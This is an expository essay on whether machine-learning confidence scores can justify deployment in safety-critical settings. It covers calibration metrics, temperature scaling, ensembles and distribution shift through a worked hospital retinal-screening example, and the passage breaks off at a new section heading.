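# Whether model confidence can justify deploying machine-learning systems in safety-critical settings

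## What a deployment decision asks and what a confidence score answers

Machine-learning classifiers learn from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into categories. Most also give each answer a confidence score, a number that looks like a probability and is meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. Developers want to use these classifiers in safety-critical settings such as cars, cockpits and clinics, where an error can injure or kill. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) points out that a wrong advisory from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system could send the pilot toward the other aircraft. Whoever approves such a system needs grounds for doing so, and the confidence score is the easiest evidence to obtain because it comes with every output.

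Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy an image classifier that labels photographs of retinas "diseased" or "healthy". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a similar case. On a trial scan, the classifier returns "healthy" with 98% confidence, and the vendor's brochure lists 98% as the typical score. The hospital expects to run 20,000 scans a year.

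The hospital has to settle whether the label on this scan is right, how often the software will mislabel scans of its own patients taken with its own cameras, and whether the harm from those errors is acceptable.

The score applies to the label in front of the doctor. A score of 98% implies 400 errors a year, or 2% of 20,000 scans, only if the scores are calibrated at this hospital, meaning that 98% of the scans with that score have the right label. Calibration is a property of a whole population of scans, so a single score can't establish it. To check it, the hospital would need a batch of its own scans with known diagnoses, which it could also use to count the errors directly.

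Whether the harm is acceptable depends on information that isn't in the image. Safety engineers measure risk by how severe a harm is and how often it happens, a principle that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Four hundred missed cases of a blinding disease would be far less acceptable than four hundred needless referrals.

Decision theory shows exactly where the costs come in. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, use a rule that goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s: accept a label only if its expected cost is no greater than the cost of rejecting it,

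$$\sum_k q_k\, C(y_k, d) \le \gamma,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of the true state $y_k$, $C(y_k, d)$ is the cost of giving label $d$ in that state, and $\gamma$ is the cost of handing the case to someone else. Say a specialist's reading costs 0.5 units. If every error costs 1 unit, the label "healthy" at 98% has an expected cost of 0.02, and the hospital should accept it. Now let a missed disease cost 40 units and a needless referral 1. The expected cost of "healthy" rises to 0.8. It is still the cheaper of the two labels ("diseased" would cost 0.98), but the scan should go to the specialist. The confidence score is the same in both cases. And the rule takes for granted that 98% is the true probability.

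Some industries tolerate so little harm that a percentage on one output is hard to relate to their safety targets. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) give the example of fewer than one hazardous behaviour in $10^9$ units of operating time. That target is a rate over operating time, so a score of 98% on an image is in different units.

### Training, test and deployment

The error rate needs a more careful definition, because a model has a different one for every source of data. Call such a source a distribution: in the hospital's case, a particular mix of patients, cameras, image quality and disease. The error rate of a classifier $f$ on a distribution $P$ is the chance that it mislabels a case from $P$:

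$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x) \ne y].$$

The vendor fits the model to cases from the training distribution, then measures its errors on held-back cases from the test distribution, which very often come from the same clinics as the training data. The hospital will use the model on the deployment distribution, which consists of images of its own patients taken with its own cameras. Generalisation is how well the model performs on inputs outside its training data, in the setting where it is actually used, and a test set from the vendor's clinics measures only part of that.

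A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in snow in Boston. Engineers can easily foresee that shift and prepare for it. Switching to a retinal camera from another manufacturer is a subtler case, since the images may look much the same to a person.

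Rudner and Toner note that there are no mathematical guarantees that a model will perform as well in use as it did in the laboratory, and Bloomfield and Rushby likewise see no strong guarantee that success in training carries over. Statistical learning theory does offer bounds on error, but *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of certification research, notes that most of them limit only the average error, not the error on any particular input. Such a bound would help the hospital with its yearly total but would not help the doctor with a particular patient, whereas a confidence score concerns the individual case rather than the total.

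Regulators ask whether a model works across its whole range of use. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants quantified bounds on generalisation and evidence that a model behaves stably across its entire operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it will operate. For the eye clinic, that domain would be a list of cameras, ages, eye conditions and acceptable image quality, none of which the vendor's 98% explicitly covers.

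### How software produces a score

A neural network for this task ends in one raw output per label. The softmax function turns the raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The usual confidence score is the largest $p_i$. Another common choice is the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when one label has probability 1 and highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, entropy is about 0.14 bits for a 98 to 2 split and 1 bit for an even split.

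With two labels, the softmax score depends only on the difference between the two raw outputs. A score of 98% for "healthy" means that its output exceeded the output for "diseased" by $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9. Outputs of 5.9 and 2.0 give that score, and so do −6.1 and −10.0, although values that low might mean that the image resembled neither class. Before any correction, the softmax score therefore measures how strongly a particular network favours one label over the other available labels. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), a paper on planning from camera images, likewise states that the predicted probabilities reflect the model's training experience and not the true likelihoods.

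Rudner and Toner give two reasons for distrusting a confidence score. One is that training aims at accurate labels rather than calibrated probabilities. They concede in a note that this is a little too strong. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true label. The loss is about 0.02 for a correct answer given at 98% confidence and 3.9 for a wrong one. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true proportions, so an ideal network with unlimited data would be calibrated on its training distribution. Real networks have limited data, and a large one can bring the loss on its training examples close to zero by pushing its scores toward 100%. This process does not ensure that its scores will be calibrated on new scans.

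Their other reason, which is harder to address, is that softmax has no output for "none of the above". If a bug splatters across a handwritten postcode, the digit reader still divides 100% among the ten digits. If a technician photographs a lens cap, the hospital's classifier still returns "diseased" or "healthy", possibly with a high score. Adding a third label does not solve this, because no developer has a representative sample of everything that is neither.

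One remedy is to stop relying on a single network. Many different settings of a network's weights would fit the training data about equally well, and they need not agree on a new scan. In an ensemble, the developer trains $M$ networks from different random starting points, sometimes on different versions of the data, and averages their probabilities:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m),$$

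where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of network $m$. The largest averaged probability can serve as the confidence score, and the spread of the individual predictions gives a separate measure of uncertainty. The networks will tend to agree on scans like those in the training data and may disagree on others.

Dropout sampling does something similar with one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, and developers commonly use it during training. If they leave it on afterwards and run the same scan through fifty times, they get fifty slightly different predictions to average and compare. Ensembles and dropout both approximate a Bayesian calculation that averages predictions over every possible setting of the weights, in proportion to each setting's probability given the data. The exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks and, as Rudner and Toner say,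 the approximations lose its guarantee.

The spread of a set of models' predictions measures their disagreement, which is only a proxy for error. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* illustrates the difference with two programmers who each approximate the sine function. Programmer A uses a Taylor expansion and can prove that the error at $x$ is at most $|x|^{11}/11!$, which is under 0.005 at $x = 3$. Programmer B trains ten small neural networks and reports how much they disagree at $x$. This disagreement is a useful hint about the error but does not bound it, and it fails as a guide wherever all ten networks make the same mistake.

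Other methods don't use the predicted probabilities. Besides approaches that quantify predictive uncertainty, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) lists training an explicit scoring function and testing whether an input fits the training distribution. The second method measures how familiar a scan is, but the model can still mislabel a familiar-looking scan.

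### Noise and ignorance

A score of 50% can arise in two ways. The disease may be at a stage where half of all eyes that look like this one are diseased, and more training images would not change that. Or the scan may come from a camera absent from the training data, so the model has little evidence for its score. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from inherently random effects, and the second epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. The practical difference, Rueß and Burton stress, is that more information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty.

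A single softmax score mixes the two. An ensemble can partly separate them. Imagine ten networks that each give 50% to "diseased", and then ten of which five give 100% and five give 0%. The average is 50% both times. In the former case every network has learned that such eyes are a toss-up; in the latter the training data have failed to settle the matter. In terms of entropy, written $H$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

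The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, but it comes entirely from noise when the networks agree and entirely from disagreement when they split. The difference matters to the hospital because noise calls for a different examination of the patient, while disagreement calls for more training data or for not using the software with that camera. This separation is only as reliable as the ensemble. Ten networks trained on data from the same clinics can agree on a scan from an unfamiliar camera and all be wrong, and the formula then counts their shared ignorance as low uncertainty.

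### Scores for language models

If the vendor offered a language model that writes a report on each scan, the hospital would need a score for a piece of text, and there are three common ways to get one. The model generates text in small units called tokens, each with a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x).$$

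The product of a language model's token probabilities measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. Rudner and Toner note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all correctly name the capital of France. The probability is split among the three wordings, and longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one.

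A user can also ask the model for its confidence and get back "98%". That figure is generated text and need not match the token probabilities. Until someone has checked such figures against results, they show only what the model tends to write when asked.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and measure how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten sampled reports describe a healthy retina, the score is 90%. Software has to group the answers by meaning first, or the wording problem returns. Estienne and colleagues give a theoretical explanation of why scores over groups of equivalent answers work better than scores over individual wordings. The score still measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same false answer all ten times scores 100%.

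### The claim and the hope against it

Safety engineers use the word "confidence" in a different sense. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, adopt an international standard's definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, where a claim is a true-or-false statement about the limits of some well-defined property. Assurance confidence in this sense is people's confidence in a statement about a whole system.

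The hospital might want to claim that the software misses fewer than 1 in 200 diseased eyes among its patients. Suppose it draws 598 diseased eyes at random from those patients and the software labels every one correctly. If the true miss rate were 1 in 200 or higher, the chance of seeing no misses would be at most $0.995^{598}$, just under 5%, so the hospital can make the claim with 95% confidence in the usual statistical sense. This calculation doesn't use the software's own scores. If the hospital then learned that all 598 eyes came from one ward with the newest camera, its confidence should fall, even though the scores would not change.

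The claim at issue, made mainly by researchers in safety assurance, is that confidence scores without rigorous assurance are a poor guide to how well a system will generalise. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) put it most plainly in *Keep your Distance*, a paper on monitoring classifiers in use, where they write that a model's probabilistic output is "not alone sufficient to establish overall trust". *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) lists unreliable confidence information among the safety concerns for perception systems and warns against reading the highest class probability as confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), which deals with automated valet parking, proposes building environmental conditions and a hazard analysis into the confidence estimate.

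Not all of these works support the claim in its strongest form. Farhad and colleagues hold that confidence scores are insufficient, but insufficient scores can still be quite informative. The claim that scores are a poor guide is a stronger, empirical one. It could hold for raw softmax scores but not for an ensemble, or only when the images come from an unfamiliar camera.

The hope that confidence scores can make systems safer nevertheless has respectable backing. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”*, which summarizes Rudner and Toner's brief, opens with the sentence "Models are likely to be safer if they can appropriately express uncertainty." It gives two mechanisms. People would rely less on less reliable outputs, and systems would take fewer harmful actions in unusual circumstances. For example, a classifier that flagged doubtful scans could be useful on the rest and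 do little damage on the ones it flagged. In the assurance literature, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* also calls confidence information a vital enabler of a safety argument, since a car with trustworthy scores could give more weight to another sensor, brake, or hand over to the driver.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears and depends on what "appropriately" means. Neither camp defends a score that is high when the answer is wrong. Rudner and Toner themselves write that a model that seems well calibrated is not guaranteed to remain so on data meaningfully different from its training data, and that researchers have studied whether calibration carries over to such data far less than whether accuracy does.

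## How calibration is measured and what it leaves out

To find out whether a model is well calibrated, a tester compares its confidence scores with the correct answers on a set of labelled cases. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$\Pr[\hat y = y \mid \hat p = c] = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat y$ is the label the model gives, $y$ is the true label and $\hat p$ is the confidence score. No finite test can check this condition exactly. A test set might contain one scan at 97.31% and none at 97.32%, and a single scan is either right or wrong. Testers get around this by pooling predictions with similar scores into bins.

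### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The diagram leaves out how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts that information back by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the predictions:

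$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on 1,000 scans and finds only two confidence values.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
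|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 564 | 94% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 70% | 400 | 240 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.006 + 0.040 = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, and most of it comes from the less confident predictions. The model is overconfident in both bins. Because the formula takes absolute values, a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would have the same ECE, even though the two faults have very different consequences in a clinic.

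### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-label tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was not true of newer designs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. They attributed the problem partly to large networks lowering their training loss by pushing scores toward 100%. In one training run, the network gained accuracy at the expense of its probabilities, with its error rate on test images falling from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy loss on those images got worse.

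Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw output by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled cases held back from training. A $T$ above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With two labels, a score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. Setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%. The largest output stays the largest after the division, so the chosen label and the accuracy don't change. On the 110-layer network, this one-number correction cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-back data and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

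With two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the scans in the same order of confidence. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves more generally that if a correction never reverses the order of two scores, any set of cases a user could select with a threshold on the new score could already be selected with a threshold on the old one. The correction gives the hospital a number it can read as a probability, which matters if it sets its threshold according to how bad each kind of error would be, but it doesn't make the hospital any better at telling good predictions from bad ones. The paper also notes that the average of several perfectly calibrated models is generally not calibrated, so a developer who uses an ensemble has to test the combined score.

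The raw errors from 2017 are a poor guide to current image models. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including grading diabetic eye disease. The classifiers they adapted from foundation models (large models already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those they trained from scratch.

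### A calibrated classifier can be useless

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are ill, and a classifier answers "healthy" with 90% confidence for everyone. It is right 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. But it misses every ill patient, or 2,000 people a year if the hospital does 20,000 scans.

A second classifier is tested on scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It labels 100 scans "diseased" at 80% confidence, and 75 of those patients are ill. It labels the other 900 "healthy" at 96% confidence, and 875 of those patients are healthy. This classifier finds three-quarters of the ill patients, yet its ECE is 0.016, which is worse than the perfect score of zero.

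The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, ranks the two correctly. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_n$ that a model gave to an event, here disease, and the outcome $y_n$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Br} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything but their best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*). ECE lacks this property, since a model can bring it to zero by reporting the average rate for everyone.

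The Brier score splits into three terms. Let $w_k$ be the share of cases that receive the probability $p_k$, let $q_k$ be how often the event happens among them, and let $\bar y$ be how often it happens overall. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. The expected squared error in group $k$ is $q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2$, which rearranges to $(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. Summing over the groups gives

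$$\text{Br} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The reliability term, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k (\bar y - q_k)^2$, measures how far the scores separate cases with different chances of the event. Uncertainty, $\bar y - \bar y^2$, depends only on how common the event is and equals the Brier score of a forecast that always gives the average rate.

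| | Always "healthy" at 90% | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.016 |
| Reliability | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Resolution | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Ill patients found | 0 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The split also shows how little recalibration can achieve. In the earlier test on 1,000 scans, the Brier score for whether the label is right is 0.134, and miscalibration accounts for only 0.004 of it. Replacing the confidences of 95% and 70% with the true rates of 94% and 60% would bring the ECE to zero but only lower the Brier score to 0.130.

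*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction. A classifier that is always wrong with complete certainty has the highest possible resolution, because its scores separate the cases perfectly. Its reliability term is 1, the worst possible value, so a tester has to read the two terms together.

### What an average hides

ECE averages over everyone who received a similar score, so it can hide differences between them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an extreme example in which half of a population has a 90% chance of the event and the other half has a 10% chance. A model that gives everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between the two groups, and the other 0.09 is noise that would remain even if predictions used group membership. Recalibration cannot remove this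 0.16, because it works from the score alone and everyone has the same score. Removing it requires a model that keeps more information about each person.

A milder version could easily arise at the hospital. Suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 scans, 800 from an old camera and 200 from a new one. If it labels 95% of the old camera's scans and 70% of the new camera's scans correctly, it gets 760 + 140 = 900 right. The bin then looks perfectly calibrated, even though the model's confidence is 20 percentage points too high for scans from the new camera.

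Averaging over labels causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier assigns 98% confidence to its label on each of 1,000 scans. It labels 900 "healthy", 891 of them correctly, and 100 "diseased", 89 of them correctly. Accuracy across the bin is exactly 98%, but the "diseased" labels are right only 89% of the time.

When there are many labels, the standard ECE checks only the probability given to the most likely one. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else on a long list. ECE tests only the 50%, although the decision to do a biopsy may well depend on the 10%. They therefore also measure calibration for each label separately. They cite work in which temperature scaling did better on the top label than a variant with one adjustable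 number per label, but worse on a per-label measure.

Finally, an average also hides a small number of errors at very high confidence, which matter most where people act on the score without checking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 predictions have a score of 99.9%, and five of those 100 are wrong. The score implies an error rate of 0.1%, but the observed rate is 5%. Because these predictions make up only 1% of the total, the gap adds about 0.0005 to the ECE even if they have a bin to themselves. They probably share one with predictions that have lower scores, since the top bin runs from 93.3% to 100% when the usual 15 bins of equal width are used.

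Guo and colleagues suggest using the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. This is the largest gap in any bin (0.10 in the first example). A gap in a small bin counts as much as one in a large bin, but this makes the measure depend heavily on bins with few cases, where the observed accuracy is mostly due to chance.

Squared error gives large errors more weight than ECE does. Siegert constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common situations, with true chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster gives the exact probability in the first five but says 100% in the sixth, where the true chance is 55%. That one error raises the reliability term to 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so this forecaster scores worse than one who says 30% every time.

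### Bins and small samples distort the estimate

The examples so far have treated ECE as known. In practice, the tester estimates it from a sample, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

Wide bins make the measured calibration error too low. If a model is overconfident at 91% and underconfident at 94%, the two errors cancel inside a shared bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error never exceeds the true error, and that for any choice of bins there are cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also recalibrated a network that classifies ImageNet photographs and measured its error on 25,000 images with increasing numbers of bins. Using a root-mean-square version of calibration error, they measured about 0.02 with 15 bins, but with finer bins they found that the error was at least twice that. They found the same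 pattern with ECE. The true error could be higher still, because each finer set of bins gives only a better lower limit.

Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the measured error. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 90% confidence, nine should be right on average, but often eight or ten will be, and any deviation counts as error. The average measured gap in a bin of ten such predictions is about 0.07, although the true gap is zero. With 1,000 predictions, it falls to less than 0.01. Adding bins to avoid the first problem makes this one worse, because each bin then holds fewer predictions. Two laboratories can therefore report different ECEs for the same model without either making a mistake.

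There are partial fixes. Meteorologists developed a correction that subtracts the expected contribution of chance from each bin's squared gap:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^2 = \sum_k \hat w_k\left[(p_k - \hat q_k)^2 - \frac{\hat q_k(1-\hat q_k)}{n_k - 1}\right],$$

where the hats mark estimates from the sample and $n_k$ is the number of cases in bin $k$. Kumar and colleagues prove that with this correction the number of labelled cases a tester needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of in proportion to it. The correction is imperfect: as Siegert notes of its use on the Brier terms, it can produce negative values for quantities that can't be negative.

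Another approach changes the model so that its calibration error can be measured. Kumar and colleagues first fit a smooth correction to the scores, then replace each corrected score with the average score in its bin. This leaves a limited set of possible scores, which a tester can check one by one. In a test on CIFAR-10, a ten-category set of photographs, using 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per label, calibration error was 35% lower than with a standard method that outputs each bin's observed accuracy.

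In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) remove the tester's choice of bins. Their procedure assumes only that the true rate never falls as the model's score rises, and it finds the bins that best fit the data under that assumption. Anyone who repeats the analysis gets the same diagram. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses this procedure to split several performance scores for solar-flare forecasts into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. As Roschewitz and colleagues observe, the total Brier score needs no bins. Separating out its calibration part still requires estimating the true rate at each value of the model's score.

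### When the experts disagree

Every measure described so far assumes that the correct label is known. For many medical scans, that label is the majority vote of several specialists. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating to such votes can make confidence scores worse in a way that the usual test does not detect.

If seven in ten specialists would call each scan in a group of similar scans "healthy", the majority vote labels all of them "healthy". The loss on these scans then keeps falling as the model's confidence approaches 100%, even though a doctor who asked one specialist at random would hear "healthy" only 70% of the time. In an artificial test with one such ambiguous group and two clear ones, temperature scaling cut the ECE against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against labels drawn at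 random from the experts' distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The effect also appears with real annotators. Tao and colleagues used photographs with about 51 human labels each, and sentence pairs for which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They fitted a single temperature twice, once to the majority votes and once to the full spread of human labels.

| ECE against individual human labels | Fitted to majority votes | Fitted to the spread of labels |
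|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ResNet-50) | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| Sentence pairs (RoBERTa-Large) | 10.55% | 3.22% |

A far more flexible correction did slightly worse than temperature scaling when fitted to majority votes, which suggests that the fault lies in the labels. One label per image from a randomly chosen annotator worked as well as all 51, so a hospital could get most of the benefit by keeping individual readings instead of only the panel's verdict. The medical evidence is weaker. On skin lesions, one model's ECE fell from 18.72% to 9.76%, but the "dermatologists" were simulated from typical rates of confusion between diagnoses, so real clinics may not see an improvement that large.

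*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the same problem with the Brier score and found it in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The loss was only 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs but 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. The largest figures deserve less weight because they come from a dataset on which the models chose correctly among three possible answers only 50 to 53% of the time. The models were small by current standards, with at most 340 million parameters, and Dogah makes no claim about larger ones.

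*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people judge cyberbullying comments to be, reports a more favourable result for temperature scaling. Without any data on disagreement, temperature scaling closed half the gap between the model's scores and the annotators' spread of opinion. A small correction fitted to the annotators' labels closed most of the rest. Developers can also account for disagreement during training. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on the spread of human labels match human uncertainty more closely than models trained on single labels.

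Tao and colleagues treat disagreement among experts as irreducible uncertainty in the task, which fits questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where there may be no answer beyond people's judgements. But a retina is either diseased or not, and a better examination or a year's follow-up will often settle it. If seven in ten specialists call an eye healthy, the chance that it is healthy could be 95% or 40%, depending on how good specialists are at such cases. A doctor can use a score that matches specialists' opinions to predict how a second reader would probably respond, but the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to learn whether the score also matches the chance of disease.

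### What better measures repair

Much of this criticism applies more to ECE and majority labels than to confidence scores themselves, and better measures fix some of the problems. A proper score removes the advantage of the classifier that calls everyone healthy. The score still has to be compared with the uncertainty term, because when 1% of patients are ill, a model can get a seemingly excellent Brier score of 0.01 by always predicting the average rate.

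Measuring calibration within groups can reveal errors that an overall average hides, but only if someone has specified the groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a demanding version, multicalibration, in 2018. It requires calibration in every group from a large, specified collection, including groups that overlap. Checking this takes a lot of data. Five cameras, four age bands and two labels make 40 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 scans has 25 per combination on average. With 25 predictions at 90% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy would average about 0.05 by chance, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Group checks also miss differences that nobody recorded, such as a technician focusing the camera badly.

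Decision-based evaluation measures usefulness directly. Estienne and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting accuracy and ECE separately, because neither measures how much users gain by accepting some answers and rejecting others. Their measure penalizes the system for each accepted error and each rejection, as in the hospital's rule for deciding which scans go to a specialist. Because users differ in how heavily they would penalize a rejection, the measure averages over all possible rejection penalties, and a parameter $n$ sets the weight of each.

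With two labels and both kinds of error treated as equally bad, $n = 1$ gives equal weight to every possible penalty for passing a case to a person, and the result is exactly four times the Brier score. Setting $n = 0$ gives more weight to low penalties, where passing a case to a person is much less harmful than making an error. Under $n = 1$, the loss for a wrong answer barely rises, from 3.84 at 98% confidence to 3.99 at 99.9%. Under $n = 0$, it rises from 6.5 to 12.4. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n = 0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

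This measure partly exposes the rare, very confident errors that ECE obscures. The evaluator must still supply the relative costs of a missed disease and a needless referral, which the paper leaves out of scope. The measure can also penalise only errors that appear in the test set, and a rare one may not (how many cases a tester needs is a question about estimating error rates). Like ECE and the Brier score, it describes the population that supplied the labelled cases, so a new camera or a different mix of patients can change the result.

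## How calibration changes when the data change

The hospital can rely on a calibration test from the vendor's clinics only if its own scans resemble the clinics' scans closely enough. The images, the share of patients who are ill, and the link between an image and its correct label can all differ. Each difference damages calibration differently and needs its own correction.

### Kinds of distribution shift

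| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of images | The chance of disease for any given image | Most scans now come from a new camera |
| Prevalence shift | The share of patients who are ill | How ill eyes look and how healthy eyes look | Screening reaches a district where the disease is more common |
| Concept shift | The chance of disease for a given image | Possibly everything about the images | Specialists adopt a broader definition of the disease |

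Covariate shift can harm a model's calibration because real models are at best calibrated on average. If a model's score for every image equalled the true chance of disease for that image, a new mix of images would only change how often each score came up. At 90% confidence, the earlier classifier was right on 95% of the old camera's scans and 70% of the new camera's. It looked calibrated because four in five scans came from the old camera. If the hospital replaces most of its cameras and the proportions reverse, accuracy at 90% confidence falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, even though the model's accuracy on each camera is unchanged.

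Concept shift can occur without any change in the images. If specialists start counting an early stage of the disease as disease, the classifier gives the same scans the same scores as before, but more of its "healthy" labels are wrong. Detecting these errors would require comparing its labels with new diagnoses.

Moving a model to a new hospital usually changes several things at once. Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration on eight tasks, four of which combine a change in prevalence with some other change. In their retinal task, the equipment, the patients and the prevalence all differ.

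### When the disease becomes more common

A pure change in prevalence has an exact correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. For a scan $x$, the odds of disease are

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{ill})}{P(x\mid \text{healthy})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. The first factor on the right depends only on how ill and healthy eyes look, which a prevalence shift leaves alone. If the prevalence changes to $\pi'$, then

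$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the classifier is calibrated for a population in which 20% of patients are ill, and the hospital uses it in one where 35% are. The odds of illness before anyone looks at a scan rise from 0.25 to 0.54, a factor of 2.15. A 50% score for disease corresponded to odds of 1 in the first population, so in the second it corresponds to odds of 2.15, or a 68% chance of disease.

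| Score for disease | True chance at 20% prevalence | True chance at 35% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The scores are now too low for disease and too high for health. A "healthy" label with 90% confidence is right only 81% of the time. This overconfidence about health is more dangerous than the underconfidence about disease.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it only divides the log-odds by a temperature. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever the temperature. The right correction adds a constant to the log-odds, here $\ln 2.15$, or about 0.77.

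To use the formula, the hospital must know the new prevalence and have reason to think that nothing else has changed. If the classifier starts giving more high scores, disease may have become more common, or the new camera may be making healthy eyes look diseased. If the camera is the cause, raising the scores further would make them less accurate. The hospital could find out which explanation is right by getting confirmed diagnoses for a sample of the new scans.

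### Distorted photographs in 2019

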